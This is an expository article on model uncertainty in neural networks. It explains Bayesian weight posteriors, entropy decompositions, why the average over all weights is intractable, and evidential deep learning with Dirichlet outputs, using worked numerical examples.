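# Model uncertainty in neural networks: what a single set of weights cannot report, and the Bayesian methods that keep a distribution over weights

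## What model uncertainty is, and what a single set of weights leaves out

Model uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which version of a model is right. In a neural network, these versions share an architecture but differ in their weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Many settings of the weights usually fit a finite set of training data about equally well, but they give different answers on some new inputs. Bayesian methods measure model uncertainty by how much these answers differ.

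Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight, called a point estimate, so it leaves no other candidate settings whose predictions could disagree. Two research traditions address this problem. The older one keeps a probability distribution over the weights, or an approximation to one. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace it to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. The younger one, evidential deep learning, dates from 2018. It keeps one set of weights and trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single list of them. Researchers in the two traditions disagree partly over terminology, so the definitions need some care.

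### Bayes' rule for weights

Write θ for a complete setting of the weights, D for the training data, x for a new input and y for its label. The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior, p(θ), which spreads probability over weight settings before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the labels in the training set. Computing it takes a forward pass: run the network on the training inputs and read off the probabilities of the true labels. Bayes' rule combines the two:

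p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the weight posterior, the distribution over weight settings given the data. The denominator, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates Bayes' rule with a medical test that is right 80% of the time, in a population where 0.1% of people have the infection. A positive result raises the probability of infection only to about 0.4%, because the many healthy people produce far more false positives than the few infected people produce true ones. For a network, the hypotheses are weight settings and the evidence is the training set. The rule raises the probability of settings that explain the labels well and lowers the probability of the rest.

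To predict the label of a new input, the Bayesian recipe consults every setting:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The integral averages the predictions from all values of θ, weighting each prediction by the posterior probability of its θ. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, also known as the Bayesian model average. Researchers can't compute the integral exactly for a neural network of useful size, so they average over a limited number of weight settings sampled from the posterior or from an approximation to it.

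Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights, θ̂, that maximises the likelihood, usually with a penalty on large weights that acts as a prior. This setting is at a peak of the posterior, and training does not compute the rest of the distribution.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty about a label can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a person measuring a table with a ruler gets slightly different readings each time, and the thousandth reading is as noisy as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A classifier trained on one photograph of a cat and 100 of dogs will fail on many cats, and more cat photographs will fix much of that.

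Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a network trained to read handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, since people would disagree about it too. A picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty, since the training set contains no information about shirts.

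The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL*, a 2026 paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that measuring additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty, but adding more examples cannot. For example, two illnesses that look identical on a scan cause irreducible uncertainty only until someone adds a blood test to the inputs. *JUCAL* presents its definitions as a guide to intuition rather than formal mathematics, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention that depends on the chosen model class and features.

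Model uncertainty here means uncertainty about the weights, given the architecture, so it is narrower than epistemic uncertainty. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of evidential methods, notes that uncertainty can extend to the model class itself, and that the usual methods cannot estimate this kind. If no setting of the weights can represent the truth, all the plausible settings may agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the answer is known.

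### The entropy decomposition

To put numbers on the split, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fifty-fifty prediction between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. The standard decomposition runs as follows, where E stands for the average over the weight posterior:

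H( p(y | x, D) ) = E( H( p(y | x, θ) ) ) + I(y; θ | x, D)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average entropy of the predictions from individual weight settings, and it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which represents model uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) set out this split as a way of choosing which data points to label next, and it is now the usual one.

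A small example shows how it behaves. Suppose three weight settings are equally probable given the data, and that for some input they assign class A the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total is 1 bit. The individual entropies are 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, which average to 0.646. The mutual information is the difference, 0.354 bits. Other sets of outputs can reach the same total of 1 bit by very different routes:

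| Probabilities for class A | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three settings: 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Three settings: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three settings: 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Two settings: 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One network: 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single network that outputs 0.5 therefore has the same total uncertainty as the three weight settings that disagree, but its mutual information is zero. Its row is identical to the one for three settings that all output 0.5.

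Mutual information is also the expected change in the weight posterior from learning the label of x and adding it to the training set, as Raina (2025) writes in *Logit Disagreement*. Here the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The three settings confirm this. Each begins with a probability of one third. If the label is A, Bayes' rule moves them to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.354 bits. Label B reverses the new probabilities and gives the same divergence. So if an input has high mutual information, we would learn something about the weights from its label.

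Some criticisms of the decomposition show up in the table. The expected entropy is only an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If the setting that outputs 0.9 is correct, the noise at this input is 0.469 bits, and if the setting that outputs 0.5 is correct, it is 1 bit. The 0.646 figure is an average over possibilities that more data would decide between. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects more generally that the literature uses one word for both the entropy that would remain after infinitely many data and several other quantities. Mutual information can also be low even when the settings disagree, if every setting gives a vague answer, as Gillis and Trappenberg report from earlier work. The row with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 is a mild case.

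Researchers disagree more deeply about what epistemic uncertainty should mean. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terminology, considers a case where two models remain plausible, each giving probability 1 to a different answer. If epistemic uncertainty is measured as disagreement between models, using mutual information, it is at its maximum of 1 bit, as the table shows. Under a set of axioms from 2023 based on how many models remain plausible, it is close to zero, because the data have eliminated all but two. Under those axioms it would peak if every probability from 0 to 1 were equally plausible, a case where mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. Neither definition is simply a mistake, but they can rank the same two cases in opposite orders.

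### Replacing the posterior with a single point

Keeping only the trained weights has an exact Bayesian description. It replaces the weight posterior with a delta function, a distribution that puts all its probability on one point:

p(θ | D) ≈ δ(θ − θ̂)

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) both describe ordinary training as approximate Bayesian inference with an extremely crude posterior, one that puts all its probability on a single set of weights. Malinin and Gales (2018) deliberately make the same approximation in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, an early evidential paper, to avoid an integral they cannot compute.

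When the posterior is a delta function at θ̂, the posterior predictive distribution is p(y | x, θ̂), and the total uncertainty in the decomposition is the entropy of that distribution. The expected entropy is an average over the single setting θ̂, so it equals the total uncertainty. The mutual information is the total uncertainty minus the expected entropy, so it is zero.

This result holds for every input x. The derivation does not depend on the loss function, the architecture, the amount of data or the network's accuracy, so no change to training can alter the result as long as only one set of weights is kept. It also applies to a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over class probabilities), whose spread describes the output and contains no information about alternative weights.

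Raina's reading of mutual information, as the expected change in the posterior after a new label, also gives zero for a single set of weights. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities by likelihoods, so a setting that starts at zero stays at zero whatever label arrives. A delta posterior assigns zero to every setting except θ̂, so a new label cannot change it. The expected change is therefore zero for both a familiar digit and a picture of a shirt. Changing the measure does not help much. The 2023 axioms, which conflict with mutual information over the two certain models, also require a value of zero when the posterior concentrates on a single model.

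In the evidential literature, Ulmer and colleagues write that with a point estimate, computing model uncertainty from the weight posterior "is not possible". In Malinin and Gales's result tables, the mutual-information column contains only dashes for a standard network. The dashes are reasonable because the score would be zero for every input and could not rank one above another.

How much is lost by using a single set of weights depends on the true posterior. If it is sharply peaked, and predictions hardly vary across the settings with appreciable probability, a delta function may be a good approximation, and the Bayesian average will barely differ from the single network's output. One would expect this with unlimited data, but modern networks are often far from that case. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), their posteriors can contain many complementary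 solutions to the same problem, and the two papers from 2020 argue that averaging can help most in that situation.

### What one network can still provide

The argument is conclusive because it covers only one quantity, the uncertainty computed from a distribution over weights. It does not rule out getting other useful scores from a single network.

One option is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) train one classifier, fit a Gaussian distribution to the internal features of each class, and treat an input as unfamiliar if its features land where the fitted density is low. They tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could flag pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar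 input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one; random guessing gives 50%. Feature density scored 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for the entropy of the same kind of network's output and 97.2% for the mutual information of five separately trained networks. The method needs a suitable feature space, because the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap in architectures without residual connections and a constraint called spectral normalisation.

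Mukhoti and colleagues call their density score a measure of epistemic uncertainty because it behaves as such a measure should. An unfamiliar input has low density, which rises once the input joins the training set. Their claim is reasonable if the term is used broadly, but the score measures where the input lies and would be the same whether or not the other plausible weight settings agreed about that input. Evidential networks also aim to detect unfamiliar inputs, through the spread of a Dirichlet output. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier, with a proof that this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

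The trained weights θ̂ can also be the starting point for a posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution centred on θ̂, using the curvature of the loss to set its width, and doesn't require retraining the network. The mutual information is zero when only θ̂ is kept, but it can vary from input to input under this distribution because there are neighbouring weight settings to compare.

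### Why softmax confidence does not fill the gap

An ordinary classifier already produces something that looks like an uncertainty estimate. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates each class's raw score (its logit) and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give a list of probabilities. The largest probability is the softmax confidence, and the entropy of the list is also used as an uncertainty estimate. Both take almost no extra computation, but low confidence is not necessarily a sign of model uncertainty.

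A single list of class probabilities cannot show why it is flat. Ulmer and colleagues give the case of two overlapping classes and a network that outputs fifty-fifty. The input may lie in the overlap, where the labels really are mixed, or the training data may not determine the answer. Malinin and Gales built a toy problem of this type from three clouds of points. When the clouds were well separated, entropy was low on the data and high elsewhere. When the clouds overlapped, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data. Malinin and Gales then used a network trained on handwritten digits to flag characters from Omniglot, a collection of other alphabets. The AUROC of its entropy was 98.8% on clean images and 58.4% after they added heavy noise to the digits during training and testing. The AUROC of mutual information, which they computed by randomly switching off units at prediction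 time (Monte Carlo dropout), fell less, from 99.3% to 79.1%.

Far from the training data, a network can instead be falsely certain. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. An input moved outward along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between the logits generally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Ten times further out, the gap is near 20 and the confidence is within about two parts in a billion of 1.

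This result has limited reach for images, because pixel values are bounded and real inputs cannot move outward for ever. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence works better in practice than its reputation suggests. Across datasets and architectures, it scored an AUROC of 75% to 99% at spotting unfamiliar images, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1% to 5%. They offer two reasons. Training spaces the classes out evenly, which leaves a large low-confidence region between them. Deep networks also learn filters for the features of the training classes, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weak or oddly combined activations that fall in that region. When softmax confidence failed, it was mainly because unfamiliar images overlapped with familiar ones in the final layer, and less because of extrapolation.

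So softmax confidence often correlates with unfamiliarity, but the correlation comes from tendencies of trained networks, and nothing guarantees it for a particular network. Mukhoti and colleagues support this by proving that if an ensemble gives input x₁ clearly higher mutual information than input x₂, while the total entropies are about equal, then at least one member must have a lower softmax entropy on x₁ than on x₂. If the totals match and x₁ has more mutual information, its expected entropy must be lower, and that average can be lower only if at least one member's entropy is lower.

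The three settings from the table output 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on one input, x₁. Let x₂ be an ambiguous input on which all three output 0.5. The settings that output 0.9 and 0.1 on x₁ each have an entropy of 0.469 bits there and 1 bit on x₂. Anyone who kept only one of those two settings would conclude that x₁ was the safer input, even though it is the one on which the settings disagree. Mukhoti and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained five networks on a one-dimensional problem. Softmax entropy was reliably high where the classes overlapped, but in the gap with no training data it could be high or low depending on the network. The mutual information of the five networks was high only in the gap.

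Much of this does not show up on standard benchmarks, because their images are mostly unambiguous and almost any high entropy must come from unfamiliarity. To remove that advantage for softmax entropy, Mukhoti and colleagues used several methods to choose which images to label next from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Test accuracy peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy but reached 70% after 240 labels with feature density. The mutual information of an ensemble also did far better than softmax entropy.

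## Why the average over all weights cannot be computed exactly

The Bayesian recipe contains two integrals over every possible setting of the weights. One gives the evidence, the denominator in Bayes' rule:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The other is the average over the posterior that gives the posterior predictive distribution, p(y | x, D).

For a single θ, the likelihood and the prior are both easy to compute. Dividing one posterior density by another cancels p(D), so we can also compute how much more probable one setting is than another. But it is hard to find the probable settings among all the others.

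Suppose that someone already had S settings drawn from the posterior, θ₁ to θ_S. The predictive integral would then reduce to an ordinary average, known as a Monte Carlo estimate:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ)

*Sampling and Monte Carlo Methods*, a set of lecture notes based on a textbook chapter by David MacKay, proves that the variance of an average estimated from S independent samples falls in proportion to 1/S, whatever the number of dimensions. The error bound therefore doesn't depend on how many weights the network has. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and 100 independent samples give the average with a standard error of at most 0.05. Averaging takes little computation, at one forward pass per sample, and the hard step is obtaining representative samples.

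The notes repeat MacKay's analogy of a boat on a lake whose crew want to find the average plankton concentration. The crew can measure the depth and the plankton wherever they stop, but they have no map. If most of the water lies in a few narrow, deep canyons, a survey that misses them will give the wrong average, however carefully the crew measure elsewhere.

### A model with an exact answer

Some models avoid the problem altogether. Take one with a single weight, y = θx + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The prior on θ is N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The training data are n observations, all at x = 1, with an average label of ȳ. The logarithm of the prior times the likelihood is, up to a constant,

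−θ²/2 − Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/2 = −((1 + n)/2) · (θ − nȳ/(1 + n))² + constant

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian curve with mean nȳ/(1 + n) and variance 1/(1 + n). With nine observations and an average label of 2, the posterior is N(1.8, 0.1). The evidence follows from the standard formula for the area under a Gaussian curve.

The predictive average can also be computed exactly. The prediction at a new input x is N(1.8x, 1 + 0.1x²), where 1 is the noise variance and 0.1x² is the model uncertainty. The total variance is 1.1 at x = 1, where the data lie, and 11 at x = 10. The point estimate θ̂ = 1.8 would give a variance of 1 at both inputs. With 99 observations instead of nine, the model uncertainty would shrink to 0.01x².

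A prior is called conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family of distributions, as it does here. *Posterior distribution*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, gives the general theorem for a Gaussian mean with known variance, and Murphy's *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (2007) collects related closed-form results. The same algebra covers linear models with thousands of weights. Their posterior is a Gaussian in many dimensions, and most of the computation is inverting a matrix, so a large number of weights does not by itself prevent an exact answer.

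### What a second layer changes

Now put a second weight in front of the first, so that y = vwx + noise. This is a two-layer network with no nonlinear units at all. Give v and w the prior N(0, 1) and keep the same nine observations. The logarithm of the prior times the likelihood becomes

−(v² + w²)/2 − 9(vw − 2)²/2 + constant

Expanding the second square produces a term in v²w², so the expression is no longer quadratic in the weights. The posterior is therefore no longer Gaussian, and the formula for the area under a Gaussian curve does not apply.

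The posterior also now has two peaks, at v = w = 1.37 and v = w = −1.37. Both give vw = 1.89, so the two networks make identical predictions. At the midpoint, v = w = 0, the density is about a ten-millionth of its value at either peak. By symmetry, the posterior averages of v and w are both 0. A network with those average weights would predict 0 for data whose labels average 2. The Bayesian recipe avoids this error by averaging predictions instead of weights.

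Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU or tanh between layers. This puts the earlier weights inside that function and takes the posterior further from any standard form. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) attributes the intractability to the combination of nonlinear activations and the large number of parameters. It compares the problem to exact inference in graphical models, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

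### Why brute force fails

An integral with no formula can still be approximated by adding up the integrand on a grid. This works well for the two-weight network, because 10 values for each weight make only 100 grid points. For 20 weights the same grid has 10²⁰ points, and each one needs a pass over the training data. At a billion points per second, the sum would take about 3,000 years. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) trains networks to read handwritten digits, and the smallest of these has 392 parameters. Trying only two values for each parameter would take about 10¹¹⁸ passes.

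Nearly all of that work would be wasted, because the region that dominates the average shrinks to a vanishing fraction of the space as the number of weights grows (*Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response*, 2024). In the one-weight model, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 1 for the prior. With twenty independent copies of that model, the posterior would fill about 0.32²⁰ of the prior's volume, or one part in ten billion, so settings drawn at random from the prior would almost never land in it.

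### Many peaks, most of them copies

The two peaks of the two-weight network are a small example of a general pattern. In a hidden layer of 10 tanh units, swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of one unit does not change it either, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). The 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ sign patterns give 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 settings of the weights that compute the same function. For a layer of 128 units, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴. In a network with several hidden layers, the counts for the layers multiply. Under the usual Gaussian prior, all these copies are equally probable.

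ReLU units have a different symmetry. Multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve. These settings are not equally probable under a Gaussian prior, which favours weights with a smaller sum of squares. Training with a penalty on large weights does not necessarily reach the smallest sum of squares on each curve. Laurent and colleagues computed that minimum for their small trained networks and found that none had reached it.

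To show the duplication, Laurent and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden units on a simple classification problem, collected 10,000 sets of trained weights and plotted the output weights. The plot had two copies of the main peak, each a mirror image of the other.

The copies do very little harm to prediction. Wiese and colleagues proved that the exact posterior predictive distribution needs only one representative from each group of equivalent settings, so a method that finds one copy of a peak loses nothing by missing the other 3.7 billion. Averaging predictions is therefore much less difficult than the number of copies suggests.

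The copies cause more trouble for methods that try to describe the weights themselves. A single Gaussian stretched to cover both peaks of the two-weight network would be centred at v = w = 0, the setting that predicts 0. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that reordered copies bias single-peak approximations of this kind, and that the bias makes predictions worse. Copies also slow down Markov chain samplers, which move through the space step by step and can get stuck on one peak or spend their time moving between equivalent ones. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019), Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues had trouble getting such chains to converge on the posterior even for a network with fewer than 100 parameters. Averaging the predictions from the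 unconverged chains still gave highly accurate results on their classification problems. This supports judging a method by its predictions, though accuracy on small classification tasks is weaker evidence that the uncertainty is right.

Missing a peak that computes a different function does change the average. Laurent and colleagues found that independently trained networks reach peaks that are not copies of each other. Some of the apparent separation between peaks, however, comes only from the order of the units. In *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023), two approximate posteriors that looked far apart could be joined by a straight line once the units of one were reordered to match the other, and the distributions along the line were still good approximations. Wiese and colleagues conclude that many short chains from different starting points use computing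 time better than one long chain, since each can find a different function.

### The infinite-width limit

The average can be computed exactly for an infinitely wide network. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its units. The weights are independent under the prior, so the contributions are independent too. If the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the number of units, the sum stays finite as the layer widens, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian. The outputs for several inputs also become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, which is determined by its mean and its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′.

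*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) credits Radford Neal (1995) with the result for one hidden layer and Matthews and colleagues (2018) with extending it to any depth. Hron and colleagues established a similar correspondence for the posterior in 2022.

What makes the limit useful is that Gaussian distributions are easy to condition on data. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k the list of kernel values between the new input x and the training inputs, and Y the list of training labels. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the labels, the model's output at x has

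mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ Y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

No integral over weights remains. The one-weight model is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, so it can serve as a check. Conditioning on the nine observations gives a mean of 1.8x and a variance of 0.1x², the same answer as before.

In the infinite-width limit, however, the kernel depends only on the architecture, the prior and the inputs, not on the labels. An ordinary network adjusts its hidden layers during training until images of the same class produce similar features. Here the similarity between two images is fixed before training, so the network doesn't learn features. The matrix K also has one row and one column for each training example, so 50,000 images give it 2.5 billion entries, and the time to solve the equations exactly grows with the cube of the number of examples. The formulas hold for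 numerical labels with Gaussian noise, but class labels bring back an integral that has to be approximated. Finally, the exact answer is for an infinitely wide network, which may behave quite differently from the finite network used in practice.

### Approximating, sampling or dropping the posterior

For finite networks, many researchers avoid the intractable integrals by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution that they can fit by optimisation and sample from directly. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) describes the exact average as an ensemble of uncountably many networks, and replaces the posterior with a distribution fitted by variational inference. Such distributions often treat every weight as independent of the others, which is called the mean-field simplification. Fitting one is close to ordinary training, but the fitted distribution can be wrong in ways that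 more computing does not fix.

Other methods sample from the true posterior. Markov chain methods need only ratios of posterior densities, so they never have to compute p(D), and the most accurate of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, serves as a reference for judging faster methods. Samples from a long enough chain follow the true posterior, but nobody can be certain that a given chain is long enough. The other objection has been computing time. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that this objection is out of date. They report that, given a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the training run that found the starting point, while older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. They also acknowledge that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters.

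The remaining choice is to drop the weight posterior and keep a single θ̂. For an evidential network, this removes the integral over weights and leaves an integral over class probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues explain that this second integral has an exact solution when the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, so one forward pass is enough.

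## The case for one set of weights: evidential deep learning

Researchers who favour evidential deep learning first point to the computation that the alternatives need. An ensemble requires several training runs, and every method that averages over weight settings needs several forward passes per prediction. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* that this extra computation has kept such methods out of wide industrial use, even though fields like autonomous driving and medical diagnosis need reliable uncertainty estimates.

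Bayesian methods take more computation than a single network, and they also require a prior over the weights, which *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) lists among the limitations of Bayesian networks. Malinin and Gales add that the weight posterior matters mainly for the pattern it produces in the predictions. Networks sampled from it should agree near the training data and disagree far from it. With tens of millions of weights, it is hard to find a prior and an approximate posterior that produce this pattern, and harder to guarantee it.

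Malinin and Gales propose training one network to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. They train it directly to make this distribution narrow for familiar inputs and wide for unfamiliar ones, and they call the width distributional uncertainty. In the usual Bayesian account, an unfamiliar input is a case of model uncertainty. Malinin and Gales treat it as a separate source of uncertainty because it calls for a different response, collecting training data of that kind.

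### From three kinds of uncertainty to one forward pass

Write π for a list of class probabilities. Malinin and Gales insert it between the weights and the label:

p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

The factor p(y | π) represents the data uncertainty, because the label would be uncertain even if the class probabilities π were known exactly. The factor p(π | x, θ) is the second-order distribution that a network with weights θ outputs for x, and it represents the distributional uncertainty. The last factor, the weight posterior, represents the model uncertainty.

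Nothing in this formula conflicts with the Bayesian average. Integrating over π first gives back the ordinary posterior predictive distribution. Integrating over θ first gives p(π | x, D), the full distribution over class probabilities, from which a Bayesian ensemble supplies only a handful of samples. Unfortunately this integral over θ is as intractable as the original one. Malinin and Gales therefore replace the weight posterior with a delta function at the trained weights θ̂, which leaves

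p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | π) p(π | x, θ̂) dπ

With a suitable output distribution, the remaining integral has an exact solution, so one forward pass gives both a prediction and a measure of its spread. Malinin and Gales assume, for simplicity, that a point estimate of the weights is good enough, given suitable regularisation and enough training data. The mutual information between the label and the weights is then zero, as under any delta posterior. An evidential network instead gives the mutual information between the label and π, which is how much the label would tell us about the class probabilities at x. This quantity depends entirely on the distribution that the network outputs.

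### The Dirichlet distribution and its counts

The usual choice for that output is the Dirichlet distribution. For K classes it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and its density at π is proportional to

π₁^(α₁ − 1) · π₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · π_K^(α_K − 1)

The mean probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A larger α₀ makes the distribution narrower around the mean. If every parameter is 1, all the exponents are zero, so the density is flat and every list of class probabilities is equally plausible.

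Observations update the parameters by adding counts. If an urn holds balls of three colours in unknown proportions π₁, π₂ and π₃, the likelihood of drawing N₁, N₂ and N₃ balls of each colour, with replacement, is π₁^N₁ · π₂^N₂ · π₃^N₃. Multiplying this by the Dirichlet density adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet with parameters α_k + N_k. Starting from Dir(1,1,1), nine balls of each colour give Dir(10,10,10), and 27 balls of the first colour give Dir(28,1,1).

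Two uncertainty scores follow from the parameters. Vacuity is K/α₀, which equals 1 for the flat Dirichlet and falls as the counts grow. The mutual information, as Ulmer and colleagues write it out, is

I(y; π) = −Σ (α_k/α₀) · ( log(α_k/α₀) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1) )

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The formula uses only differences of ψ, which for whole numbers are short sums, such as ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3. The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. As in the Bayesian case, the score is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy, but the average is now over π instead of θ.

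| | Dir(1,1,1) | Dir(10,10,10) | Dir(28,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations added to a flat prior | none | 9 of each class | 27 of one class |
| Mean | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 |
| Vacuity | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy of the mean (bits) | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.420 |
| Average entropy (bits) | 1.202 | 1.538 | 0.379 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.383 | 0.047 | 0.041 |

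Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(10,10,10) have the same mean, so an ordinary classifier would output the same three probabilities for both. But Dir(10,10,10) represents good evidence that the classes are equally likely, while Dir(1,1,1) represents no evidence. Vacuity doesn't depend on the mean, so it is the same for Dir(10,10,10) and Dir(28,1,1). Mutual information is also nearly the same for these two.

Any softmax classifier defines a Dirichlet distribution if α_k is the exponential of the logit for class k. The mean of this Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies α₀, the sum of the α_k, by 148 but leaves the softmax output unchanged. As Malinin and Gales point out, ordinary cross-entropy training therefore leaves α₀ undetermined, so an evidential network needs a loss that determines it.

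A person at the urn counts real draws, but a training set rarely contains a second copy of the image x, so there are usually no repeated draws to count. Instead, the network learns a function that outputs the counts. Ulmer and colleagues warn that ordinary training does not push the network to make the Dirichlet flat for the right inputs. The methods that follow differ in how they train it to do so.

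### Penalising evidence for the wrong classes

The name evidential deep learning comes from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), which draws on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. That theory allows a person to assign belief to a whole set of possibilities, and so to express "I do not know". The network has a ReLU in place of the final softmax, and its K non-negative outputs are treated as amounts of evidence e_k, with α_k = e_k + 1. The belief in class k is e_k/α₀ and the uncertainty, called the vacuity, is K/α₀. The beliefs and the uncertainty sum to one. For Dir(28,1,1), the belief in the first class is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.1. Dividing the uncertainty equally among the three classes gives the first class 0.933, which is its mean probability under the Dirichlet.

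Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses. One was the negative log-probability of the true label under the Dirichlet mean. Another was the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet. Both produced excessively strong beliefs and less stable results, so they settled on the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet. With y_k equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it is

Σ (y_k − α_k/α₀)² + Σ α_k(α₀ − α_k) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

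The left-hand sum is the squared error of the mean, and the right-hand sum is the variance of the class probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues prove that adding evidence for the true class always lowers the error term.

This loss is not enough by itself, because a network could reduce it by adding unfounded evidence for every class on images it cannot classify. If the true label is the first class, the loss is 0.833 for Dir(1,1,1), 0.688 for Dir(10,10,10) and 0.011 for Dir(28,1,1). Dir(10,10,10) predicts the same class probabilities as the flat Dir(1,1,1), but its loss is lower because its variance is smaller.

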